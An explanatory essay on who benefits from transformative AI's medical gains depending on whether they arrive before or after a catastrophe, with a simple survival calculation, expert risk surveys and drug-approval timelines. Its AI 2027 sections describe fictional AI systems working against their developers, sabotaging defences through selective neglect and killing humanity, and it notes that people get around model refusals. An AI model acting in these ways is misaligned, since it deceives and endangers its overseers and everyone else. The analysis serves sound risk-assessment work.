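# Distributing the benefits of transformative AI when they arrive late or after a catastrophe

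## What it means for the gains from AI to arrive late

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy, science and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Many researchers hope it will bring large gains, above all in medicine, and many also fear it could cause a catastrophe. Delay and catastrophe would both affect who benefits. Some of the people who could use a new treatment will die of ordinary causes before it exists. A catastrophe could kill many more, destroy the hospitals and governments that would have delivered the treatment, or leave people alive with no say over who gets it.

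Suppose AI-led research is on course to produce a cure for a common cancer ten years from now. If a catastrophe strikes in year 12, patients will have had two years to use the cure, and anyone who survives may still have it. If the catastrophe strikes in year 3 and kills everyone, nobody will be left to develop the cure or need it. If it strikes in year 3 and kills one person in five, the survivors might get the cure on schedule, fifteen years late because the laboratories are gone, or never.

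### The terms

The comparison with the industrial revolution goes back to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. According to Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, most people who read that one-line definition misunderstood it. Karnofsky had also given a longer definition, under which AI qualifies if it meets any of three conditions: it could do all the work of human scientists in developing some other technology that drives such a transition; it could do most of the full-time jobs of 2016 at roughly the cost of hiring people; or it is itself the driving technology, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

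A system can meet this standard without being an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can, or a superintelligence, which would far exceed people in virtually every field. One of Karnofsky's examples is a system that speeds up a few very important areas of science and is limited elsewhere. So the cancer cure could come from an AI that is very good at biology and little else, years before or years after anyone builds an AI that could seize power.

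Late gains are benefits that arrive after some of the people who could have used them have died. Nearly every medical advance is late in this sense. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Bostrom (2026), uses a figure of about 170,000 deaths a day, so lateness is a matter of degree. The length of the delay matters because the possible gains are large. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts that, in a world of rapid AI progress, life expectancy would jump by ten years and over a million fewer people would die from diseases that nobody can yet eradicate.

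A terminal catastrophe, such as human extinction, leaves nobody to benefit from AI. A survivable catastrophe leaves survivors, who may or may not be able to obtain the gains. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) similarly distinguishes "terminal" from "endurable" risks, but it also counts a risk as terminal if it leaves its victims alive with their prospects irreversibly crippled, for example by permanent enslavement. An AI system that took permanent control and kept humanity alive could therefore be terminal by Bostrom's definition and survivable by the one used here. The definition used here suits a problem of distribution better, because people living under such a system would still fall ill and a cure could still reach them.

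*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticizes Bostrom's scheme for putting violence on a planetary scale in a lesser category so long as humanity could recover. Whether or not that criticism holds in general, it applies to sharing the gains from AI. Extinction would leave nobody to share them with, so the hard choices about sharing all concern catastrophes that people survive.

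### Four orders of events

The gains may come before the catastrophe, for example if the cure arrives in year 10 and the catastrophe in year 12. People who have access to the cure in between benefit, though some for only two years. Earlier gains can also reduce the later harm. A population with better vaccines and faster drug design would probably lose fewer people to an engineered pandemic.

A catastrophe may come before the gains from AI and leave survivors. The gains would then arrive too late both for the people it killed and for those who died of ordinary causes in the meantime. Survivors would have only the laboratories, factories and clinics that remained, which might exist in some countries and not in others.

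Harms may also prevent the gains altogether. Extinction does this, but a catastrophe with survivors can too, if it destroys the industry and knowledge the treatment depends on, or if whoever holds power afterwards withholds the treatment.

Finally, gains and harms may arrive together. The research group Forethought, in *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?*, foresees the same burst of progress producing "new miracle drugs and new bioweapons". This is plausible because much of the knowledge that helps a biologist block a virus also helps someone else build a worse one. The speed at which treatments reach patients then matters a great deal, since one that takes five years is little use against a pathogen that reaches them in five weeks.

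People may have some influence over the order in which technologies arrive. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) contrasts a path on which AI changes little until a sudden breakthrough yields superintelligence with one on which research and economic growth speed up well before superintelligence arrives. It argues that investment and adoption could change the order by favouring some technologies over others.

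### The basic calculation

A rough count of the beneficiaries needs three factors: the chance that no terminal catastrophe comes before the gains, the share of people who survive ordinary causes until then, and the share of survivors who get access. Write c for the yearly risk of terminal catastrophe, m for background mortality (the yearly chance of dying from causes other than AI), T for the number of years until the gains arrive, and a for access. Then:

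share of people alive today who benefit = (1 − c)^T × (1 − m)^T × a

If 1,000 people face background mortality of 0.8% a year, about 923 of them (0.992^10, or 92.3%) will survive ordinary causes until the treatment arrives in year 10. With a 2% yearly risk of terminal catastrophe, the chance that none has struck by then is 0.98^10, or 81.7%, which lowers the expected number alive to 754. If 60% of them get the treatment, the expected number who benefit is 452.

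The figure of 754 is an average over two futures. In one, with a probability of about 82%, some 923 people are alive and 554 of them get the treatment. In the other, nobody is alive and no doses are needed, so anyone planning how many doses to make should plan for 923 people.

Of the 548 people who miss out on average, 77 die of ordinary causes and catastrophe accounts for another 169. The remaining 302 are alive and go without. Changing one input at a time shows how much each of them matters:

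| Change to the example | Expected number alive on arrival | Expected number who benefit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 754 | 452 |
| Gains arrive in year 5 | 868 | 521 |
| Gains arrive in year 20 | 569 | 341 |
| Catastrophe risk of 1% a year | 835 | 501 |
| Access of 80% | 754 | 603 |

Raising access from 60% to 80% does more here than halving the wait or halving the risk. This depends partly on the starting values, since there would be little left to gain if access were already at 95%, but low access is a realistic starting point. The World Economic Forum warns that, by default, personalised therapies may become available only in well-resourced health systems.

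The death rate is the most reliable input. INED's *All countries* (2026), a table of United Nations projections from the French demographic institute, lists 7.7 deaths per 1,000 people worldwide in 2026, or 0.77%, close to the 0.8% in the example.

The 2% is only an illustration, and it is high compared with the survey evidence. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median AI expert estimated that, if AI progress is rapid, there is a 5% chance by 2050 of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. That is roughly 0.2% a year. Some catastrophes of that size would leave survivors, so a terminal one ought to be less likely still. With 0.2% in place of 2%, the number who benefit rises from 452 to 543.

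Some prominent people give much higher estimates. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists around 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. An annual risk of 2% comes to 18% over ten years, which looks moderate beside these figures. But the estimates have no common deadline, and "doom" means extinction to some people and the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control to others. Geoffrey Hinton, who has offered 10% to 20%, calls such numbers gut feeling.

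### Where the sum goes wrong

Births keep the world's population young, but a fixed group of 1,000 people gets no newborns, so its death rate climbs as it ages. Our World in Data's *Death rate* (2024) warns that a crude death rate is not adjusted for age. In INED's table, Europe has 11.4 deaths per 1,000 people and Africa 7.5, even though Europeans live about fifteen years longer, because more than a fifth of Europeans are 65 or older, compared with fewer than 4% of Africans.

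At a constant annual death rate of 0.8%, the average person would live another 125 years. Bostrom's models of when to launch superintelligent AI instead use 2.5%, to match a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, and at that rate only 776 of the 1,000 would survive ordinary causes for a decade. That is too pessimistic for a short wait, since most deaths in a young population come later. The true figure is probably a little below the 923 given by the 0.8% rate, and the error from using that rate grows with the length of the delay.

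The risk of catastrophe changes as well. Rearranging the same yearly risks within the first ten years doesn't affect the result, but moving some of the risk past year 10 does. A harder problem is that the risk and the arrival date both depend on the speed of AI progress. Faster progress would probably bring the cure sooner, but it also raises the danger. The experts' median estimate for the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 is 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The table therefore shouldn't be used to choose an arrival date without accounting for the change in risk. Suppose that rushing halves the wait to five years and doubles the yearly risk to 4%. About 470 people benefit, which is barely more than the original 452 and well below the 521 in the table for the same five-year wait with the risk unchanged.

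Catastrophe and access also depend on each other, and for survivable catastrophes this is the most serious gap. If one strikes in year 3, kills 200 of the 1,000 people and is not followed by a terminal one, about 738 people are alive in year 10. If access stays at 60%, 443 of them get the treatment. If the catastrophe also cuts access to 20%, only 148 do, so more people miss the treatment because of reduced access than because the catastrophe killed them.

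The sum also leaves out what happens after the treatment arrives. A patient who is cured in year 10 and dies in a catastrophe in year 12 counts as much as one who lives another forty years. This hardly matters for a vaccine against a passing epidemic, but it matters a lot for a treatment that slows ageing, because nearly all the benefit comes decades later. For that kind of treatment, counting life-years would be better than counting people.

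### Whose interests count

Counting only people alive today assumes the person-affecting view, one side of an old dispute in ethics. On this view, the interests that matter are those of people who already exist or who will exist whatever anyone decides now. Extinction in year 3 is terrible because of the harm to the 1,000 people who die. The absence of later generations doesn't make it worse, since there is no one for whom it is a loss. Delay is also very bad on this view, because people die in each year of waiting and benefits to those born later don't make up for their deaths. Bostrom's 2026 paper adopts this view and leaves the alternative for other work.

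The impersonal view also counts the value of possible future lives. If a catastrophe kills all of the 1,000 people instead of 900, the outcome is worse by 100 deaths on a person-affecting view. On the impersonal view, it is also worse by the loss of everyone who would have descended from those 100, which could be a vastly larger number. Delay matters less on this view, because a cure that arrives in year 200 can still help the people alive then. As Bostrom acknowledges, even very long delays can be worthwhile on the impersonal view if they lower the risk of an existential catastrophe. Critics reply that nobody suffers by never being born. Defenders find it hard to accept that the end of humanity would be no loss beyond the deaths of the people alive at the time.

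Prioritarianism, which is compatible with either view, holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. This is different from saying that a poor person gets more use out of a hundred dollars than a rich one. In Bostrom's example, the rich person has run out of cash and needs a taxi home, so the money would do either person equal good, but a prioritarian would still give it to the poor person. Applying the principle to medicine requires an account of who is worse off, such as the person with the fewest years left or the one whose whole life will be shortest, and rules for rationing scarce treatments depend largely on that choice. The basic sum leaves out how well off the recipients are, so it comes to 452 whether the treatment goes to the richest 60% of survivors or to a random 60%. A prioritarian would think the first outcome worse even if every patient gained the same number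 of years.

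## Working out whether benefits or harms come first

The basic calculation requires a date for the cure and a date for the catastrophe. Scenarios of the future with AI rarely give the two together. The cure tends to appear in a passage about the booming economy and the catastrophe pages later, so readers have to place both on a single timeline themselves.

Forethought's paper on the first type of transformative AI suggests five questions to ask about each change. What technical capabilities does it require? Who is investing in it, or will have reason to, and who might resist? How long would people take to refine and adopt it? Does the existence of one technology make it likely that another already exists? Could funders push it ahead of the others? A sixth useful question is what each change makes possible next, because early changes affect who holds power and what tools people have when later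 ones arrive.

A new cancer drug and an engineered virus both require AI that is very good at biology, so they should become feasible at about the same time. The drug should attract more investment, because companies and patients everywhere want it and hardly anyone wants the virus. But the virus would spread faster, because it passes from person to person, while the drug needs trials, factories and clinics. So the drug could easily be developed first and still reach most people after the virus does. Who benefits depends on when each one reaches people rather than when it is developed.

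The paper sketches three paths that leave patients in very different positions. On the "silent intelligence explosion" path, the sudden breakthrough described earlier, AI improves itself so quickly that superintelligence arrives before patients have benefited much. Any further benefit would depend on that one system being safe.

On the "turbocharged economy" path, where growth and research speed up first, medical gains come early, but along with them come mass redundancies, new trillionaires and a range of dangerous technologies that society has to learn to handle as it goes.

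If "epistemics" come first, AI changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate before it changes much else. These changes wouldn't directly cure anyone, but they could help governments see a danger coming and agree on a response, or they could mislead governments on a large scale.

Forethought doubts the silent path, since technology rarely advances in a single large jump and today's systems already look close to useful in many fields. In footnotes to the newsletter version, *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, Forethought adds that about a billion people were using chatbots every week three years after ChatGPT's launch, and that smartphones and navigation apps went from rare to common in under a decade. This is good evidence about how fast software spreads, but weak evidence about medicine, because new drugs have to go through clinical trials. Even if AI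 greatly sped up the economy, information tools would probably spread first and drugs some years later.

### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known scenario to try this on. A fictional company, OpenBrain, uses its AI systems to speed up AI research. In autumn 2027 its staff find signs that the latest system, Agent-4, is working against them, and a committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to keep using it. The story then splits into two endings.

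In the race ending, the committee votes six to four to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve its own interests. American and Chinese systems later combine in a single one, Consensus-1, under what people take for a peace deal, and Consensus-1 kills humanity in mid-2030. Put on one calendar, the ending looks like this:

| When | What people receive | State of the danger |
|---|---|---|
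| December 2027 | A booming economy and impressive new apps | Probably the last month in which people could keep control |
| Mid-2028 | New medicines every week, though approval is still slow; generous help for people who lose their jobs | Agent-5 has nearly complete autonomy |
| Late 2029 | Cures for most diseases, an end to poverty, a luxurious basic income and endless entertainment | Consensus-1 has no rival and could overpower everyone |
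| Mid-2030 | Nothing more | Biological weapons kill most people within hours, and drones kill the rest |

So the gains come before the catastrophe. People have a stream of new medicines for about two years and cures for most diseases (the narrative doesn't list which) for roughly half a year. The gain in years of life is very small. At a death rate of 0.8% a year, about 16 people in 1,000 would ordinarily die between mid-2028 and mid-2030. If the new medicines saved all of them, each would gain one year on average before the killing, or 16 life-years in total. In the killing, the 1,000 people lose about 40 years each, or 40,000 life-years.

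The top row of the table matters most to anyone planning ahead. The deaths come in 2030, but people lose their last real chance to prevent them around the end of 2027, before most of the gains arrive. The gains then make matters worse, because more people come to trust the AI with each good month.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes six to four to slow down. Researchers shut Agent-4 down, go back to models whose written reasoning they can follow, and by April 2028 have a superintelligence that seems to do what they intend. By October 2028, new medicines arrive every week. In 2029, many diseases have cures, and basic income and foreign aid end poverty even in developing countries. Nobody releases a bioweapon, although a small committee may end up ruling through the AI.

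On this timeline, slowing down delays the new medicines by about four months and saves everyone's life. The delay looks short partly because the slowdown ending rests on technical assumptions that Kokotajlo and colleagues themselves call optimistic. Someone who followed only the medical news could not tell before 2030 which of the two endings they were living through.

The order of events depends more on the gaps between dates than on the dates themselves. In the story, AI outperforms the best human programmers in March 2027. AI Futures, the group behind it, reports that Kokotajlo's median date for a similar milestone has moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. At that milestone, a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI ones.

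### Whether defences would keep pace

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, says he thinks the scenario's race ending is inconsistent. He points out that an infographic in the scenario implies cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029, yet in mid-2030 attackers have grown stronger while people are still as easy to kill with a virus as they were in 2025.

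Buterin lists defences that should have arrived in between. Ventilation, air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light might cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold. Devices that tell people within hours that they are infected might cut it threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system might cut it by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold reduction, which Buterin thinks would stop every airborne disease known today, including measles. The margin for measles is small, because one patient infects some 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, and an outbreak dies out only if that number falls below one. But none of these defences requires superintelligence, and the story leaves five years to install them.

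This would not be a human victory. Buterin accepts that a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous, and that filters do nothing against tiny armed drones. He hopes that an AI already in a strong position wouldn't risk an attack that might partly fail. Even that requires that local authorities outside the AI's control run physical security, and that the AI can neither hack their defences nor talk people out of defending themselves.

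Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answered that in the race ending nobody on humanity's side is left to build these defences. The best AIs, which would also be designing the filters and vaccines, are all misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their makers did not intend. They could run showy defensive projects and neglect the few that would stop them. Tom Davidson, a researcher who joined the discussion, thought that such neglect might reveal the misalignment, because OpenBrain's staff could ask human experts for the fifty most promising defences and check which ones the AI had left off its own list. Kokotajlo doubted that the staff would agree on which omissions were suspicious, but conceded that real events would probably be messier than the clean strike in the story.

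The two sides make different assumptions about who supplies the medicine. If several companies have AI of similar strength and at least one of those systems is trustworthy, defensive medicine should arrive along with the cures, and the race ending puts events in the wrong order. If a single misaligned system supplies all the medicine, patients may get the cures they ask for without the protection they don't know they need. A scenario that doesn't specify who makes the medicine therefore can't settle whether benefits or harms come first.

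A human attacker could also start an engineered pandemic without a misaligned AI. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues that AI will provide the knowledge needed for such an attack before it provides protection against one. AI models can refuse to help with weapons, but people find ways around refusals, and some competitor's model will probably be less careful. More fundamentally, AI speeds up biology as a whole. The essay assumes that nobody today could build an airborne pathogen that kills everyone, and that without AI people would probably learn how within a hundred years. If AI produces a century of progress in a decade, the knowledge will exist by 2036 even if every model refuses to help.

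On this argument, the danger lasts until an AI is powerful enough to shut down all such work, which would mean taking control of science away from humans. The sooner superintelligence follows AI that is useful in biology, the less time people spend exposed to engineered disease, but the less time they have to make the superintelligence safe.

The best reply comes from a commenter on the same essay, who agrees with most of it but points out that people can steer AI as well as speed it up or slow it down. They can train it for defensive work and use it to spot new pathogens and early signs of weapons research. This wouldn't remove the danger but might delay it for a long time. Another commenter cites cybersecurity as a precedent. Anthropic's Mythos model can exploit software flaws and help fix them, and the company first gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their systems before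 attackers had a similar model.

The cybersecurity precedent applies only partly to biosecurity, because a software patch can reach millions of computers overnight, while someone has to fit an air filter in each building. A third commenter, who disputes the comparison, thinks that biosecurity is in much worse shape than cybersecurity and that the United States is less ready for a pandemic now than before COVID-19. By default, then, biological danger probably rises first, and how long it stays high depends on how early people start building the defences.

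### Gains that depend on surviving the danger

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote about the benefits and the dangers in separate essays, which makes it easy to miss which would come first. *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) contains some much-quoted medical hopes, such as the elimination of most cancer. *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) covers the dangers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the second essay more valuable for its remedies than for its warnings.

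A blog commentary, *Dario Amodei’s 《The Adolescence of Technology》*, explains how the two essays fit together. The 2024 essay describes a civilisation that handles the risks well, and the 2026 essay is about what goes wrong if AI of the same level arrives before society and politics are ready for it. On this reading, powerful AI arrives first, and the cures follow only if people get through the danger. Anyone who includes the hoped-for medical benefits in the basic sum therefore has to multiply them by the chance of getting through.

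In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak (2026), a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, works backwards from bad outcomes. He sorts them into catastrophic misuse, loss of control to AI, seizure of power by a few people, a global shift towards authoritarian states, and a "hot mess" in which many smaller failures combine. Barak is an optimist overall but guesses that, if things go badly, the hot mess is the most likely of these.

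Barak's example begins with job losses that turn the public against AI. Construction of data centres slows, computing power runs short, and companies reserve it for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack, and the US government stops the general release of new models. From then on, only the laboratories and the security services use the best systems. China begins a secret programme of its own, and eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

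In this scenario, unlike in either ending of *AI 2027*, people lose access to the best AI well before the war because of a decision meant to protect them. Barak worries in particular about a world that holds AI back in healthcare and self-driving cars while rushing it into autonomous weapons. In that world, the harms would come before the benefits even if both technologies were ready on the same day.

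### What 272 experts expect by 2030

Scenarios show what could happen but not how likely it is. The broadest recent evidence on how likely harms are is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey led from MIT and the University of Queensland. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then answer again. Of the 272 panel members, who came from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included staff of the Korean and British AI safety institutes, corporate risk managers, academics and government policymakers.

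The experts considered 24 risks, but each person rated the severity only of those they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. They did this once on the assumption of no new precautions and once on the assumption that companies and governments take pragmatic, cost-effective ones. These are the average chances they gave to catastrophic harm:

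| Risk | No new precautions | Pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralised power and unfair sharing of benefits | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing unintended goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new precautions, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With new precautions, five stayed above 10% (the first three in the table, plus environmental harm and inequality) and none fell below 5%.

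In these figures, a catastrophe means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, so humanity would survive nearly all such events, and none of the percentages can be used as c, the yearly risk of a terminal catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments that set the bar at 800 million deaths produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The panel may also overestimate the risks, because some members volunteered and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than proven forecasters do. The rows cannot be added together, because one disaster could count under several headings.

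The experts gave no dates for benefits, so the study covers only the timing of harms. Five years is a short time in drug development, so if the panel is even roughly right, some serious harms could well arrive before most of the medical gains. The row on centralised power is directly relevant to a, the share of survivors who get access. One expert called centralised power perhaps the most persistent risk, because the organisations that build AI are also the best placed to capture its benefits. The panel judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to nearly every risk, and gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for preventing them.

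### Changing the order

If the order of events decides who benefits, people have a reason to change it. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection arrives first. In biology, that meant developing vaccines, protective gear and sensors before anything useful for weapons.

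The idea has since gained practical backing. Buterin revived it in a 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, interviewed Buterin about it and pointed listeners to def/acc (short for defensive acceleration), a programme at the start-up investor EF. Barak calls for the same thing in more detail, listing early detection of new viruses, vaccines that developers can produce quickly, better protective equipment, and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Because open models keep improving, Barak sees refusals by AI models mainly as a way to buy time to build these other defences. Forethought would also bring forward tools that help people understand their situation and coordinate, since these should help with whatever comes next.

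The same research helps both vaccine designers and weapon designers, and *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* argues that nobody can advance biology without also spreading knowledge of the dangerous parts. This is a strong objection to speeding up biology in general, but a much weaker one to developing air filters, ultraviolet lamps and DNA screening, from which an attacker learns almost nothing. Vaccines fall somewhere in between. A defensive programme should therefore begin with equipment that works against many pathogens and needs little new knowledge of any of them.

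Kokotajlo worries instead that some threats can't be defended against in this way. Societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because people can't wear body armour all the time. Kokotajlo thinks superintelligence is similar, and that the most powerful AI at any given time has to be trustworthy itself.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a newer scenario from the team behind *AI 2027*, accordingly proposes changing the order of benefits and harms on a much larger scale. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade spent making it safe and spreading the technology's power widely. The economy grows very fast during that decade. Many of the medical gains could then come before people risk losing control, whereas in the race ending of *AI 2027* most come afterwards.

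The dual-use problem could also make a ban hard to check. Barak points out that inspectors may struggle to tell research that makes AI safer from research that makes it more capable, and that a developer might disguise the training of a new model as ordinary use of an old one. If inspectors can't check compliance, a ban could hide the order in which benefits and harms arrive without changing it.

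### Signs that a scenario has the order wrong

A common fault in stories about AI's future is that AI improves only one side of a contest. Buterin found this in a pessimistic story, but optimistic ones have it too. For example, a story is incomplete if AI is designing cures for hundreds of diseases but nobody has become better at making pathogens.

Another mistake is to assume that once something has been invented, it will reach the people who need it. In the race ending, approval of new medicines is still "excruciatingly slow" in mid-2028, yet by late 2029 there are cures for most diseases. The scenario doesn't explain who made the doses or how they reached a rural clinic. Buterin's argument about defences has the same weakness. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit filters in everyone's buildings, but he doesn't address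 who would pay for them and let the installers in.

It also helps to check that causes come before their effects. Producing medicine on a new scale requires factories, for example, so the factories should appear first. *AI 2027* passes this test, since its robot factories produce a million machines a month by the end of 2028, a year before the cures. If a scenario dates the catastrophe by the deaths, the reader should also look for the last moment when people could have prevented them.

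Finally, the order should hold if the dates change. Kokotajlo and colleagues think that the events of 2027 could plausibly run up to five times faster or slower than in their story, so doubling or halving each gap between events is a modest test. If that reverses the order, the answer to which comes first should be given as a probability. The order in the race ending is fragile because cures for most diseases arrive only about half a year before the killing. With one more year of trials and factory-building, most patients would never have received them.

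## Estimating how long an AI-discovered treatment takes to reach approval

The ten-year wait for the cancer cure in the basic calculation is close to the time a new drug takes today. Most of that time is spent testing the drug in people. So far, AI has mainly sped up the work before human trials.

### The stages and their failure rates

Most new drugs start with a target, usually a protein involved in the disease. Chemists look for a molecule that attaches to the target and changes what it does, then try it on cells and animals. Getting a molecule ready to test in people normally takes four to five years, according to DonanımHaber's *Tamamen yapay zeka ile tasarlanan bir ilaç*, a Turkish news report on AI drug design.

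Trials in people follow, in three phases. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* lists typical figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which fill the three trial rows here:

| Stage | People tested | Typical time | Share that move on | Where AI helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, molecule, animal tests | None | 4–5 years | Few | Finding targets, designing molecules, predicting toxicity |
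| Phase I: safety and dose | 20–100 | Several months | About 70% | Screening out toxic molecules beforehand |
| Phase II: first signs of benefit | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% | Choosing suitable patients |
| Phase III: comparison with the alternative | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | 25–30% | Recruitment, but not follow-up |
| Review by the regulator | None | 6–12 months | Most | Drafting the application |

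Multiplying the three trial rates gives a drug that enters Phase I about a 6% chance of getting through Phase III. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, the geneticist Ruxandra Teslo puts overall success at about 10% and average Phase III success at 57.8%, twice the FDA's figure. Using Teslo's Phase III rate raises the 6% to 13%, before regulatory review. The two sources probably count different sets of drugs, and 10% is a reasonable middle value.

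The longest times in the table add up to about seven years of trials. A policy paper from OpenAI gives an average of nearly 7.5 years, so much of the time probably passes between phases, while companies raise money, sign up hospitals and wait for permission. *Harnessing AI to Accelerate Innovation in the Biopharmaceutical Industry* (2024), a report from the think tank ITIF, puts the research cost of one new drug at up to $2.83 billion.

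Manufacturing runs alongside the later trials and can delay the whole process if the treatment is hard to make. Pills are easy to make, but CAR T therapy, which turns a patient's own immune cells against cancer, needs a separate batch for each person.

Finding new uses for old drugs is a shorter route, which the science writer Saloni Dattani and Jacob Trefethen of Open Philanthropy discuss in a 2025 podcast episode, *Artificial intelligence is transforming how we discover and develop new medicines*. Researchers tested xanomeline against Alzheimer's disease in the 1990s and noticed that it reduced hallucinations. It became an approved treatment for schizophrenia in 2024, paired with a second drug that blocks its effects on the gut. Trefethen hopes AI will spot more such uses, and manufacturers already know how to make many of these pills cheaply.

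### Where AI-designed drugs stand in late 2026

The clearest case of AI saving time is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which gradually scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to design the molecule and to choose its target, a protein that nobody had linked to fibrosis. DonanımHaber reports that early discovery took 18 months and involved 78 molecules, and that the drug was ready for human testing in under two years.

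Progress since then has been much more typical. According to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*, the FDA granted rentosertib orphan-drug status, which carries incentives for developing rare-disease drugs, in February 2023. In a Phase IIa trial, 71 Chinese patients took one of several doses or a placebo. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. This is promising because existing drugs only slow the decline. But only some of the 71 patients took the highest dose, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that lasts years.

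According to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026), the Phase III trial will test the drug on 320 patients for 52 weeks. The first patient took a dose in September 2026. In a statement from Insilico Medicine (2026), the lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, estimated that approval would take three to four years from the start of Phase III under favourable conditions, which means 2029 or 2030. AI may have saved two or three years at the beginning, but even on Xu's estimate, approval would come more than six years after the orphan designation.

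Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, is closer to approval. It beat a rival pill from Bristol Myers Squibb in a direct comparison (Gardner, 2026, *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*), and the FDA should decide on it in early 2027. People disagree about whether it is an AI drug, because its discoverer, Nimbus, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation of molecules.

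As of October 2026, the FDA had approved no drug that AI discovered or designed. AIAIAI.FYI also records failures, including one candidate that its developer dropped in Phase I and another that failed in Phase IIa. With so few results, nobody can yet tell whether AI-designed drugs succeed more often than other drugs.

AI can also help with the trials themselves. Researchers at the University of Cambridge used it to re-analyse a failed Alzheimer's trial, separating patients whose disease was progressing slowly from those declining fast. *AI Reveals a Hidden Effect in a Failed Alzheimer’s Trial* estimates that a new trial would need 82 patients per arm if it were limited to the slow group, compared with 762 if it included both. Recruiting 164 patients takes far less time than recruiting 1,524. But each patient still has to be followed for as long as before, and a benefit found by dividing up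 a failed trial often disappears when researchers look for it again.

### Amodei's compressed century

*Machines of Loving Grace* makes the best-known argument for a much faster pace. Amodei predicts that powerful AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress within 5 to 10 years of such AI existing. By powerful AI, he means a system that can do nearly everything a biologist does, including designing experiments and directing people or robots to run them.

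Amodei thinks that more than half of all progress in biology comes from roughly one discovery a year, typically a new tool for measuring or altering living things. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could have been made sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a natural defence system in bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Many also don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue them in parallel. Amodei guesses that powerful AI would make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

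Amodei doesn't expect intelligence to remove every delay. Cells take days to grow, animal experiments take months, and human trials take years. Clean data are scarce, and the body is so complicated that it is hard to isolate the effect of any one part. He is therefore very sceptical that anyone could fit a century of progress into one year.

Amodei thinks clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and researchers need a huge study to detect a benefit that small. The mRNA vaccines against COVID worked very well and were approved in nine months, though Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. If each drug takes about a year, with many drugs in testing at once and a few attempts at each, the compressed century looks possible.

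The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. But a smaller trial is faster only if the benefit shows quickly.

### Why a good drug can still be slow

Teslo objects that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed, and gives osteoporosis as an example. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, and their response to a drug predicts its effect in people so well that 83.7% of Phase III osteoporosis trials succeed. Yet those trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion, because fractures are rare and researchers have to wait for enough of them. Only two osteoporosis drugs are left in late-stage development.

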